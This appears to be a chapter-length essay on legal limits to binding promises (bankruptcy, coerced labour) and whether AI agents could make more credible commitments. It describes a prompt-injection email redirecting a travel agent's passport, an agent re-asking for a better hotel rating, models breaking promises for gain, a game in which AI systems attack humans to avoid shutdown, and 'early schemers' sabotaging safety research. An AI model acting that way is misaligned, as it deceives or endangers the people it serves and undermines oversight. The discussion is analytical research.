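The timing suggests that the reform caused the fall. Rates for high-risk groups had moved in line with other borrowers' rates until Congress passed the law in April 2005, and then dropped. Subprime lending was booming in those years for other reasons, but the estimate was only slightly smaller when the researchers left out 2007 or allowed subprime rates to follow their own trend. They could not measure credit limits, though, and a card company may raise the rate after a customer signs up.

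In the earlier example with a hundred loans of 1,000 dollars, each bankruptcy added about 11 dollars to what every other borrower owed. Gross and colleagues' estimate implies 7 to 9 dollars a year on a loan of that size. Lenders may have kept some of the savings, and some people the reform kept out of bankruptcy probably never repaid in full.

The estimate also gives a rough idea of what a borrower might gain by waiving the discharge. Suppose she has a 3 per cent chance of going bankrupt in a year, and a waiver would reduce it to zero. If the same relationship held, her interest rate would fall by 2.1 to 2.7 percentage points, saving her 105 to 135 dollars a year on a 5,000-dollar debt. The reform did not come close to abolishing bankruptcy, so this calculation extrapolates far beyond the evidence. It also applies only to someone who can already get a card. Someone every lender turns down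 might gain much more from being able to waive.

### What people lost when bankruptcy became harder

Gross and colleagues also linked hospital records to credit reports for people who went into hospital in California without health insurance. They left out anyone who had been in hospital in the previous three years, so that most admissions would be unexpected. Before the reform, an uninsured stay raised the chance of filing for bankruptcy within two years by 1.49 percentage points. After the reform, it raised the chance by only 0.43 points, about 70 per cent less. The bills had not become any easier to pay, since in both periods a stay added nearly 7,000 dollars to the debts that creditors had sent to collection agencies.

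Congress had aimed the reform at people with high incomes who could afford to repay. But filings fell about as much in poor neighbourhoods as in rich ones, and the average income of those who filed did not drop. The reform seems to have deterred people in real financial difficulty along with any who were abusing the system.

By a rough calculation, the reform would have prevented 17 or 18 bankruptcies a year among a thousand subprime borrowers who each owed 5,000 dollars on a card. If everyone paid the new rates, the group would also have saved 63,000 to 79,000 dollars a year in interest, or 3,600 to 4,500 dollars for each bankruptcy prevented. Each person who would have filed still owes at least the 5,000 dollars, and people close to bankruptcy usually owe much more. Much of the effect is therefore a transfer from a few people in serious trouble to many who each save a little.

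### Earnings, homes and lives

The effect of bankruptcy protection on the people who receive it is harder to measure. They usually file after losing a job or falling ill, so they would probably do worse than their neighbours whatever the court decided.

Dobbie and Song (2014) avoided this problem in *Debt Relief and Debtor Outcomes* by using differences between judges. Most American bankruptcy courts assign cases to judges by a blind rotation, and some judges dismiss far more cases than others, so two people in the same position can get different results by chance. Dobbie and Song linked 500,000 filings to tax and foreclosure records and estimated the effect of Chapter 13 protection on filers whom a lenient judge would protect but a strict one would turn away.

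Over the next five years, protection raised these people's earnings by an average of $5,562 a year, about a quarter of what they had earned before filing. It lowered their chance of dying within five years by 1.2 percentage points and their chance of losing a home to foreclosure by 19.1 points. The foreclosure figure warrants some caution because it is larger than the entire foreclosure rate among people whose cases were dismissed.

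The difference arose mainly because people who were turned away did much worse, while those who received protection earned about as much as before. Creditors can usually garnish up to a quarter of a debtor's take-home pay, which they collect directly from the employer. The effect on earnings was larger where the law allowed more garnishment. People who received protection were also more likely to keep the same job and stay in the same state, perhaps because they had no reason to hide from creditors.

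Dobbie and Song's figures imply average earnings of about 22,000 dollars before filing. If a debtor without protection earns 5,562 less, she has about 16,600 left, and creditors could garnish at most roughly 4,150 of that, which is less than she lost in earnings. A borrower who waives protection to pledge her future wages may therefore lose considerably more than the lender gains, even if she values some of the free time. These results fit Thomas Jackson's prediction that debtors would work less if creditors took the extra pay, although foreclosures and lost jobs probably explain part of the fall in earnings.

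Dobbie and Song's main results concern Chapter 13. Most people use Chapter 7, where almost every case ends in a discharge and the judge makes little difference. Dobbie and Song compared the few Chapter 7 filers whose cases were dismissed with the rest. Those who got protection earned 1,639 to 1,936 dollars more a year and lost their homes slightly less often, but were no more likely to be alive after five years. This comparison is weaker than the one between judges, because people whose Chapter 7 cases are dismissed are probably unusual in other ways. The study also starts when people file, so it leaves out the higher interest that borrowers pay beforehand because bankruptcy exists.

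### Insurance or cheaper borrowing

*Consumer Bankruptcy* (Livshits, MacGee and Tertilt, 2007) weighs the higher interest against the protection, using a model of people who borrow and save over a lifetime with uncertain earnings and occasional large unexpected bills. It compares the American fresh start with the rule that many European countries had until recently, under which people remained liable for their debts for life.

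Lifelong liability and discharge help with different problems. Young people often earn less than they will later and would like to borrow against their future income. Lifelong liability makes that borrowing cheaper, since lenders know the debt will last. A discharge gives people partial insurance against bad luck.

Livshits and colleagues found that the better rule depends a good deal on how long the bad luck lasts. Suppose someone loses 5,000 dollars of income in a single bad year. She does best to borrow 5,000 and repay it when her pay recovers, so she wants cheap loans. If she instead loses 5,000 a year for the rest of her career, borrowing only delays the problem because her pay never recovers, so a discharge is worth far more to her. Large bills, such as medical costs, also strengthen the case for the American rule.

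In an earlier version of the paper, Livshits and colleagues concluded that the American system might be desirable for reasonable values of the model's inputs. That finding concerns the average person, and someone with a secure career and good health insurance might still do better under lifelong liability. The model also applies each rule to everyone, so it does not show what would happen if each borrower could choose between them.

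### The student-loan exception

Student loans are a poor test of what lenders would offer if borrowers could bind their future wages, even though these debts normally survive bankruptcy. The federal government makes most of the loans, sets the same interest rate for every borrower on a given type of loan, and generally lends to undergraduates without checking their credit. Because it ignores the risk of default when setting these terms, it has no reason to lend more or charge less when that risk falls.

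Private lenders do respond to risk, and the 2005 reform made most private student loans as hard to discharge as federal ones. But the private market was growing rapidly at the time and shrank sharply in the 2008 financial crisis, so it is difficult to isolate the reform's effect by comparing lending before and after 2005.

The effect on default is uncertain even in theory. A graduate who can pay but would have preferred a discharge now has a stronger reason to keep paying. One who cannot pay will default under either rule, and may stay in default for years without a discharge. The credit-card results do not settle the question, because a card company can lower a customer's limit or close her account when she becomes a worse risk, while a student lender has already paid for the degree.

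### British workers who could go to prison for leaving

Until 1875, a British worker who broke an employment contract committed a crime under master and servant law, while an employer who broke one could only be sued. The law grew out of medieval rules about farm labour, and Naidu and Yuchtman trace how Parliament extended it to new industries in a series of statutes, including one in 1823. Britain therefore industrialised under the kind of law that Justice Holmes later defended in *Bailey*.

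Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive contract enforcement*, studied when employers used this power and what happened when they lost it. When the prices of textiles, iron and coal rose, firms in those industries wanted more workers, and prosecutions went up. We would expect this if employers were using the courts to keep workers from taking better offers.

Suppose a miner has agreed to work for a year at 20 shillings a week. Coal prices rise, and another pit offers 26. His employer must pay him more or lose him if he is free to leave, but can keep him at 20 if leaving means prison. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalty, wages rose more in counties that had prosecuted more workers, which suggests that miners in this position were then able to bargain for more.

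Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) reproduced all the study's regression tables in *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*. That makes a calculation error unlikely, but it does not prove that the change in the law caused the rise in wages. Industry was probably also growing in counties with many prosecutions, so wages there might have risen faster anyway.

British workers seem to have earned more once the law no longer let them make promises enforceable by prison. If the change in the law caused the increase, it counts against the idea that workers gain from being able to bind themselves. The likely reason, given in Justice Jackson's opinion in *Pollock*, is that the right to leave forces employers to compete for workers.

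Some workers may have lost security when they gained the freedom to leave, though, because an employer who can hold on to his workers in a boom can better afford to keep paying them in a slump. The wage figures do not show whether employers spent less on training afterwards, which is the loss Krawiec and Oman worry about.

Workers may get larger advances when employers can hold them to a debt. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, Yucatán, Mexico, had a boom in henequen, a plant fibre. Alston, Mattiace and Nonnenmacher report in *Coercion, Culture, and Debt Contracts* that estate workers' debts grew as landowners tried to attract them and tie them to the estates. It seems that people who can pledge only their labour can borrow more where the law lets them pledge it, but they give up bargaining power in return.

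### Why AI counterparties might behave differently

All of these studies examine human borrowers and workers dealing with lenders and employers run by people. The results may differ with AI agents, in some ways that would help people and others that would hurt them.

The studies mostly compare people who faced the same legal limits as their closest competitors. Subprime borrowers paid somewhat more for credit because bankruptcy existed, but none of their competitors for loans could promise never to go bankrupt. A person competing for a customer against an AI agent that can make firmer promises might lose the whole deal, and the credit-card data don't show how often that would happen.

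Lenders also charge for bankruptcy risk partly because watching each borrower closely is expensive. An AI agent might be able to pay out a loan in small amounts and check the work before each payment, as the shopkeeper did when he paid the cabinetmaker in stages. If this were cheap enough, the cabinetmaker would need to promise much less at any one time, and the legal limits would matter less to her.

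Hart and Moore's result depends on the lender needing the borrower's skill. If an AI system could run the cabinetmaker's machine well enough to earn 15,000 dollars a year instead of 6,000, the lender would have no reason to fear that she might quit, and he would finance the whole purchase. But a system that good would also compete with her for customers, and the machine might no longer earn 20,000 in her hands. Similarly, British workers gained from the right to leave because employers needed to keep them. An employer who could replace them with software would have less reason to match a rival's offer.

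The model also assumes that the lender will renegotiate when the borrower threatens to quit, because half of 40,000 dollars is more than 12,000 in rent. Suppose an AI lender could bind itself never to renegotiate, and the cabinetmaker knew it. She could then borrow the full 30,000 and owe 15,000 a year. She would stay, because she would keep 5,000 a year, whereas if she quit she would lose the machine and get nothing. The lender's commitment would make her promise credible even though the law did not let her bind herself. But she would bear more risk than the model includes. If the machine earned only 14,000 in the first year, the lender would take it, even if giving her more time would have left them both better off.

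## The case that the limits put people at a disadvantage with AI agents

An AI lender that could bind itself never to renegotiate would make it easier for the cabinetmaker to borrow. But AI agents may also sell goods and services, and an agent that could bind itself to finish a job would compete with her for customers. The argument that the legal limits put her at a disadvantage has four steps:

1. Those who can make reliable promises get better terms than those who cannot.
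2. AI agents may come to make promises that they cannot break.
3. The law stops people from binding their own work and future income as firmly.
4. AI agents may therefore prefer to deal with each other rather than with people.

Schelling's work on bargaining supports the first step, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) applies the idea to AI. An assistant that can commit more credibly, to people or to other assistants, is more likely to get what its user wants, possibly at someone else's expense. In support of the second step, DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) that computer systems "could be much better than humans" at letting others see how they work and at making conditional commitments, although systems at the time could not do this. The third step follows from the rules on forced labour, personal services and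 bankruptcy. The fourth is only an inference from the other three.

Suppose an AI agent that buys services for a chain of shops receives two offers to keep the chain's books for a year, one from a human bookkeeper and one from another AI agent. Each would charge 10,000 dollars, and both would do the work equally well. The buyer estimates a one-in-ten chance that the bookkeeper will leave for a better job, which would cost the chain 4,000 dollars that it could not recover from her. If the AI seller could not leave, its offer would be worth 400 dollars more than hers, so she would have to charge 9,600 dollars to compete. She cannot close the gap by agreeing to a court order that would keep her at work, because no court would grant one. If she cannot afford to work for less than 10,000 dollars, she loses the contract.

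The gap would shrink if the chain paid her monthly and could replace her quickly. The gap also depends on the AI agent really being unable to leave, which is the hardest part of the argument to establish.

### Programs that read each other's code

In the simplest model of an unbreakable promise, each side has a computer program decide for it. Each program can read the other's code and base its choice on what it finds.

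Suppose two AI agents, A and B, buy parts for different companies. Each company will make 1,000 dollars on its next order without help. Each agent also has price data worth 2,000 dollars to the other company, but preparing it would cost the agent's own company 1,000 dollars. The agents decide at the same time whether to share their data.

| | B shares | B keeps its data |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A makes 2,000, B makes 2,000 | A makes 0, B makes 3,000 |
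| A keeps its data | A makes 3,000, B makes 0 | A makes 1,000, B makes 1,000 |

Whatever B does, A makes 1,000 dollars more by keeping its data, and the same is true for B. So both keep their data and make 1,000 dollars each, although they could have made 2,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs in the same proportions as in Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

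Now suppose each company must submit a program that will decide for it, and each program can read the other's text first. Both companies submit the same one: "If the other program is identical to this one, share. Otherwise, keep the data." The texts match, so both programs share and each company makes 2,000 dollars. If A's company instead submits a program that always keeps its data, the texts don't match, so B's program keeps its data too and A's company makes only 1,000 dollars. Any other change to the text would also make B's program keep its data, so A's company can't do better by switching. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium when neither side can gain by replacing its own. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this definition in 2004, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) still uses it.

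*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea of a program that cooperates only with copies of itself to papers from 1984 and 1988.

Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two programs that always keep their data are also in equilibrium, since neither company gains by sharing alone. The terms can also be lopsided. Suppose both companies submit the same program, which has A always share and B share 60 per cent of the time, but keeps the data if the other program's text differs. A's company would average 1,200 dollars and B's 2,400, but A's company would still accept because it would otherwise make 1,000. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove more generally that, with strong enough commitments, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if each side gets at least what it could secure if the others worked against it.

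The matching program is also fragile. Critch points out that adding a comment, which doesn't change what the program does, is enough to make its counterpart stop cooperating. Two companies that wrote their programs separately would almost never produce identical text.

Researchers have found ways around this. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a program that looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. When two such programs meet, Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that both find the proof, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. A program that always keeps its data cannot trick them, because there is no proof that it will share.

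Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simpler method. His program shares with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. If both companies use it, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends when a program shares at random, which takes 20 attempts on average. Every program in the chain then copies that choice, so both companies share. Against a program that never shares, Oesterheld's would give its data away 5 per cent of the time, losing 50 dollars on average.

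All these results assume that the program shown is the one that will run, and that its text reveals what it will do. Neither is easy to ensure for an agent built on a large neural network. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) noted in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that this kind of mutual transparency had not yet found practical applications.

### A contract that an agent cannot break

Another approach is to control what an agent can do, so that nobody has to understand how it thinks. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a design in which an agent must prove that each action complies with a contract before taking it.

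In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agency built its agent and runs it for its own profit, and the family cannot inspect it. The contract works as follows:

1. The two sides write their terms in a formal language that a computer can check. The agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros to the trip, including fees. It may send the passport only to the designated consulate, and it may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. An AI model and a prompt that both sides have approved supply the ratings.
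2. A program called the Airlock takes custody of the passport and of a separate 300-euro fee, which it holds in escrow until the job is done. Both sides check beforehand that the Airlock is running the software they agreed on. The agency's agent works inside it and can reach the outside world only through the contract's tools.
3. Whenever the agent wants to use a tool, it submits a proof that the action will keep to the terms whatever happens next. The Airlock itself works out what the agent has to prove, so the agent cannot substitute an easier claim.
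4. A small program checks the proof. If the proof is correct, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent receives an error message.
5. When the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa, it can collect the 300 euros without the family's approval. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back.

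The agency's agent in the example is not very honest. It tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but it cannot prove that the hotel meets the standard because nobody has rated it. It asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again, hoping for a better one, and gets the same recorded answer. It then finds the Hotel Aurora, which scores 8, and commits 900 euros to a room for the first night. To book another room for 700, it would only have to prove that 900 plus 700 is no more than 2,000. A third room for 500 would bring the total to 2,100, so no valid proof would exist.

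Later the agent reads an email, supposedly from the visa office, with instructions to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. This is a prompt injection, an instruction that someone has planted in material an agent will read. The agent tries to comply, but the Airlock blocks the request because the address does not belong to the consulate. This check works without detecting the trick or having any information about the agency's commission.

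Proofs suit this purpose because checking one is usually far easier than finding one, just as checking a completed crossword is easier than solving it. The agent finds the proof, and the two sides have to trust only the simple checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what the tools do.

Those descriptions are a weak point. If a payment service can charge a fee that its description leaves out, a correct proof could still lead to overspending. The contract may also fail to express what the family wants. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. Writing good contracts and finding proofs in time may also cost more than many deals are worth. The design's logic has been set out and checked by computer, but Ciliberto and colleagues leave tests of its practical use to later work.

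The guarantee also covers less than "unbreakable" suggests. The agency's agent cannot misuse the passport or overspend, but it can stop working. The family would then get its 300 euros back but have no trip. In this respect the Airlock resembles the injunction against Johanna Wagner, which stopped her from singing elsewhere but could not make her sing for Lumley. To give the agency more reason to finish, the family would have to offer a larger fee or ask for a deposit.

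The family is bound too, because it cannot refuse to pay once the agent proves the job is done. People can therefore use at least part of this mechanism themselves.

### When language models wrote their own contracts

Experiments with simpler contracts give some idea of how much AI agents gain from binding promises. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had language models play a game in which two players cross a board of sixteen squares. For each move, a player gives up a chip that matches the colour of the square. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the start and goal squares. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip, and a player who doesn't reach it scores nothing.

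The researchers used 80 boards. On 20, neither player could finish without the other's chips, on 40 only one player needed help, and on the remaining 20 both could finish alone. Each of six models played against a copy of itself.

In the main version of the game, players could promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep the promise. On average, they failed to make 32 per cent of the promised payments that fell due. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B, a small model from Alibaba. Some of the players who failed to pay had run out of chips, so not every failure was deliberate.

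The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, another AI model turned the agreed terms into a list of who would give a chip for which square. Once both players accepted the list, the game transferred the chips automatically, and a player who had no chip to give scored zero. With these contracts, the players' combined score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

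Enforcement did not help when the terms stayed in ordinary language. In that version, a judge model reread the negotiation at every turn and decided whether the agreement covered the next move. On the boards where each player needed the other, both finished 61 per cent of the time without a contract, 79 per cent with a contract in code, and only 46 per cent with one in ordinary language. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to get both players to the goal. Players with ordinary-language contracts made fewer of the extra trades they still needed, often because they assumed the contract was sufficient.

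On the boards where only the weaker player needed help, that player scored 68 per cent more with a contract in code, while the stronger player did about as well as before. This fits Schelling's idea that being able to make a binding promise is valuable to someone with little else to bargain with. It also suggests that the bookkeeper could be at a disadvantage if her competitors could make such promises and she could not.

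But no people took part in these games, and both players always had the same power to commit. The results therefore show what enforcement can add to a deal between two AI agents, not whether an agent would choose another AI agent over a person to get enforcement. The models were also fairly old or small when the study appeared, and most played each board only once under each set of rules.

### Secrets that an agent could forget

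Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI system that could credibly commit to erasing private information someone had shown it. People cannot make this commitment, because they cannot forget at will and may later leak what they know, even by accident.

Suppose an inventor wants to sell a new recipe for varnish. A buyer will not pay until he has seen the recipe, and by then he no longer needs to. A confidentiality agreement lets the inventor sue him if he uses it, but she may struggle to prove that he did. An AI agent could read the recipe, decide what it was worth, and either buy it or delete it. If she could verify the deletion, she would have good reason to show the agent the recipe first.

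DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a related problem between two countries on the brink of war. One has a strong army and wants to prove it so that its neighbour offers a better settlement. But inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences, which the neighbour could then attack. So the country refuses inspection, the neighbour underestimates its army, and they go to war. If each side could show its information only to a counterpart that had already bound itself not to exploit it, they could settle instead.

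These cases support the claim that AI agents may be able to make better promises than people, but not the claim that the law holds people back. The varnish buyer could not forget the recipe even if every limit on self-binding were repealed. The advantage may be hard to achieve in practice. As Ciliberto and colleagues point out, an agent that runs on an outside company's servers sends that company whatever it reads, so the inventor would have to make sure that the company deleted the recipe too.

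### What stronger commitments could do harm with

An agent that can make a credible promise can often make a credible threat. Hammond and colleagues observe that victims of ransomware would have more reason to pay if the hackers could bind themselves to restore the stolen data. Someone who controlled automated weapons could back complicated demands with threats that no one would doubt.

A commitment that nobody can cancel is also dangerous if it rests on a mistake. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear response even if an attack incapacitated its leaders. Hammond and colleagues use it as an example of a deterrent that, once triggered, would have left little chance to stop a war. They also describe an American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute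 to override the system but trusted it.

People may hand such decisions to AI agents because a threat is more believable when no human can intervene. If several agents can make binding commitments, each may rush to commit before the others, and they may end up with incompatible demands, like two members of Schelling's imaginary cult who have both named a final price. Hammond and colleagues suggest keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions, restricting where agents may make binding commitments, and designing agents that can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change.

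In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä gives a reason to worry less about complicated threats. If an agent is hard to understand, its target would have to make an effort to verify that its threat was sincere, and could refuse to do so. Someone who hopes to gain from a trade has more reason to cooperate with the checks. But Leskelä accepts that simple automatic devices are well suited to destructive threats.

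The same power could be used against the agent that has it. If a planted email can persuade an agent to send a passport to a stranger, another might persuade it to accept terrible terms it could never revoke. The Airlock would stop an agent from violating an existing contract, but not from carelessly signing a bad one. Like Schelling's secret ballot, the limits on human promises give people some protection against this.

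### Are AI agents easier to believe?

The four-step argument depends on AI agents being more believable than people, and Leskelä doubts that they will be. Recent progress in AI has come mostly from training larger systems rather than from understanding how intelligence works, and systems built this way may be as hard to read as a brain. Biologists have a complete map of the 302 neurons of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and still do not understand most of what they do. Early writers on AI safety often imagined that advanced systems would have designs so clear that other systems could check their intentions directly.

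Leskelä, discussing promises between AI systems, suggests that people might even be more honest than AI systems and easier to believe. People share an evolutionary history and have adapted to living in groups, while two AI systems trained by different methods may have very little in common. This directly challenges the idea that AI systems would prefer to do business with each other. If two agents cannot judge each other's intentions, neither has a special reason to choose the other over a person.

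Leskelä suggests that AI systems could start out as poor promise-makers and later redesign themselves to be more transparent, because transparency would bring them more trade. Even then, an agent could have altered something in its surroundings before the redesign, and checking for every such trick would take a lot of work.

Leskelä also considers having a much more powerful system judge whether other agents are sincere, but running it might use more resources than the agents gained from trading. Chains of trust would use fewer. If A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have dealt with each other before, A and C could make agreements through B. People already use such chains to do business with strangers, so the chains would not obviously give AI agents an advantage.

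Proof-carrying contracts avoid much of this problem because the Airlock never looks inside the agent. It works equally well whether the agent is honest, dishonest or hijacked. But it controls only what the two sides have handed over to it. The travel agency could still favour its partner hotel in deals outside the contract, and many promises, such as one to give good advice, are hard to write down in terms a computer can check.

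### Promises with nothing behind them

Current agents also make promises they have no way to keep. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) opens with a chatbot that says it will remind someone about something tomorrow, although it will not run again until that person writes to it. This is called an empty commitment in the paper, meaning a promise to act later that nothing in the agent's tools or setup can carry out.

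They wrote or collected 293 requests of this kind, such as reminders to pay the rent or requests to say when a job had finished, and gave them to four fairly small, openly released models. The models had no tools for acting later and no description of their own setup. In 45.9 per cent of replies, they made an empty commitment or falsely claimed to have done something, such as setting a reminder. The best model failed in 35.5 per cent of replies and the worst in 59.7 per cent.

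An AI model did most of the marking, and it was stricter than the human reviewers. After allowing for its false alarms, Tang and colleagues estimated that the overall rate was at least 31.5 per cent. The requests were also chosen to invite such promises, so the rate in everyday conversations would be much lower.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a far more capable model, failed in only 4.4 per cent of replies under the same conditions. It usually replied that it could not do what the person wanted. The 4.4 per cent figure is less certain because GPT-6.1 Sol also marked the replies, including its own.

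Telling the small models plainly what they could not do cut their failure rate from 45.9 to 25 per cent. A second program that checked each reply and had the model rewrite the bad ones cut it to about 3 per cent. Giving the models a scheduling tool also helped, but they failed to call it for 7.6 per cent of the promises that needed it, leaving aside replies that mainly asked for more details.

These failures have little to do with dishonesty or temptation. The chatbot gains nothing by forgetting the reminder, so a penalty for breaking the promise would not help. A buyer who relied on such an agent would still be let down, just as the shopkeeper would be if the cabinetmaker sincerely promised to finish a job she had no tools for. But the buyer would have an advantage over the shopkeeper, because whether an AI agent can keep such a promise depends on its setup when it speaks, and someone with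 access to the setup can check before relying on it.

### Keeping one's word and being held to it

An agent may keep a promise because it is disposed to, or because something outside it prevents or punishes a breach. In the board game, Haiku 4.5 kept nearly all its promises without enforcement. Qwen-3-30B kept very few, but a contract in code transferred the chips it owed whether or not it would still have chosen to hand them over.

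An agent's reliability helps the other side only if they can recognise it. Leskelä notes that an agent may sincerely value keeping its word without giving anyone else a reason to believe that it does. A long record of kept promises is useful evidence, but an agent that plans far ahead may behave well while the stakes are low and cheat when they are high. Tang and colleagues cite research by Shi and others in which AI models broke public promises when doing so benefited them.

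Records are harder to use when people can start, stop and replace agents at will. A buyer might learn something about other copies of Haiku 4.5 from its record in the game. But a company can give a copy different instructions, or claim to be using one model while it runs another. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving each agent a unique identifier and monitoring what it does, so that it can build a reputation.

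*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists four kinds of outside support for a promise: reputation, a trusted third party that makes decisions for both sides, contracts, and hardware. Most are common in human business, and a person can have more of them than an AI agent does. The cabinetmaker has customers she could lose and 20,000 dollars' worth of property that creditors can reach. An AI agent with no assets, no lasting identity and nobody who will answer for it in court offers less security than she does, no matter how rarely it breaks its word.

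## The case that other obstacles matter more

An AI agent with no assets or backer makes a poor promisor, and it generally cannot enforce promises made to it either. Suppose an agent acting for itself, rather than for an owner, offers to design a range of cupboards for the cabinetmaker, and she promises it 6,000 dollars in return. If she keeps both the designs and the money, the agent has no remedy. The law does not generally treat an AI agent as a person, so it cannot own the money, make an enforceable contract or bring a claim.

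The damages a court would award, D in the inequality for a credible promise, are therefore zero. The smaller of D and A is then zero too, however much property she has. That leaves only her reputation, which is worth 5,000 dollars to her, less than the 6,000 she would save by not paying. Even if she waived bankruptcy relief or pledged her wages for life, the agent would be no better off, because it could not enforce those promises either. Repealing every limit on self-binding would raise A but leave D at zero.

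An AI agent's lack of legal standing is not an obstacle when it acts for a person or a firm. The chain of shops can sue its bookkeeper whether a manager or a piece of software hired her. But when an agent acts for itself, its lack of standing comes before the question of how firmly people can bind themselves.

### Why Salib and Goldstein would let AI agents sue

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that giving AI systems this right would make people safer. They mean systems that are roughly as capable as people, can plan, and have different goals from their owners. Under today's law, the owner of such a system may delete it, retrain it or take whatever it earns, and the police and courts would back the owner. Salib and Goldstein model this situation as a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack is any attempt to permanently stop the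 other side from pursuing its goals, including shutting a system down.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs get 1,000, humans get 1,000 | AIs get 5,000, humans get 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs get 0, humans get 5,000 | AIs get 3,000, humans get 3,000 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. The numbers are illustrative, but they reflect an assumption that striking first is advantageous.

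Threatening to punish the AI system would not help, because it already expects humans to destroy it. A ban on deleting AI systems might do a little better. If humans could still make a system work for them but had to leave it 1,500 of the 5,000, it would rather obey than fight for 1,000, and humans would keep 3,500, more than they would get by leaving it alone. But if an attack on a peaceful opponent yielded only 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both, because the AI system needs more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000. The system would also have reason to doubt the ban, since every concession to it leaves humans with less.

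The two sides cannot rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore look to small, ordinary trades, such as computing power in return for a new vaccine. In their example, each side gains 3 from a trade if both keep their word, and a court makes cheating unprofitable. An attack would gain 5,000, but it can happen only once and ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side would have gained 5,001.

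For this to work, AI systems would need the right to make contracts, the right to own property and the right to sue for deliberate damage. If a system had no property rights, its owner could confiscate its earnings. If it couldn't sue, anyone could threaten to wreck its equipment unless it accepted bad terms. Companies already have all three rights. Salib and Goldstein would not let AI systems copy themselves freely, improve themselves at will or keep their activities private, because each could upset the balance of power.

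The sum of 5,001 ignores impatience. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just require more trades, but this holds only if impatience is slight. In their example, if each trade is worth 1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300. Trade beats attack only if the value falls by less than 0.06 per cent per trade. Two sides that trade thousands of times a day might meet that condition, but two that make a few large deals a year would not.

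Even patient players might fight, because if each expects the other to attack, each does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights for AI systems could help by signalling that humans mean to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people, including an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But AI systems may not respond to trade as people do.

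If the cabinetmaker's agent could sue her, it would be in much the same position as the shopkeeper. It could claim 6,000 dollars in damages, but her exempt property and her right to a discharge could limit what it collected. The limits on self-binding would begin to matter to the agent only once it could sue.

### People who make promises on an agent's behalf

Other proposals try to manage without legal rights for AI systems. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, doubts that such rights are desirable or that they could arrive in time. The alternative, whose core Nardo credits to a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil, uses human intermediaries. Suppose an AI company wants a system to do safe and useful work for two years, and offers a million dollars in return:

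1. The AI system names several people it trusts.
2. The company signs a contract with each of them. They agree to recommend publicly that AI systems work for the company. The company agrees to pay them if the system does its work properly and would spend the money acceptably.
3. Each person promises the system to spend the money as it asks.
4. If the company refuses to pay, they can sue it in their own names.

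The public recommendation is included because a contract normally needs each side to give something. No court would enforce the promise in the third step, so the system has to trust the people it named. But it does not have to trust the company or rely on a court to side with an AI system against a human. It can also spread the risk. If ten people in different countries each receive a tenth of the money and one keeps their share, the system loses 100,000 dollars.

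*Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a foundation instead. An early schemer is a system that secretly pursues its own goals but is too weak to have much chance of taking control. The company might pay it to reveal those goals, report security holes or stop sabotaging safety research. The company would donate the payment to the foundation, earmarked for that system. Trustees would represent the system's interests, but could not do anything illegal or endanger humanity. Most of the money would stay in escrow until researchers had better tools for judging whether the system had kept its side of the deal.

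Nardo calls this the "Chartered Trust" scheme. The AI system has to trust the foundation rather than the company. The law may help, since the founders would try to bind the trustees legally to their task. Redwood Research accepts that this could be hard because the legal system wasn't designed for it, so it wants trustees who care about the work.

A company can make up for some doubt by offering more. A system that thinks it has an even chance of being paid will value an offer of $1 million at $500,000, so the company would have to double the offer to make it worth $1 million to the system. But a very large offer may look like a trick. Redwood Research also suggests paying at once where a system can show immediately that its behaviour has improved, so that AI developers build a record of keeping their word.

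In a later comment, Nardo wrote that legal rights for AI systems rely most on courts, Weil's scheme relies most on individuals, and the chartered trust falls in between. Nardo had come to think that a promise to an AI system would be credible mostly because particular people habitually keep their promises, rather than because of legal or cryptographic mechanisms.

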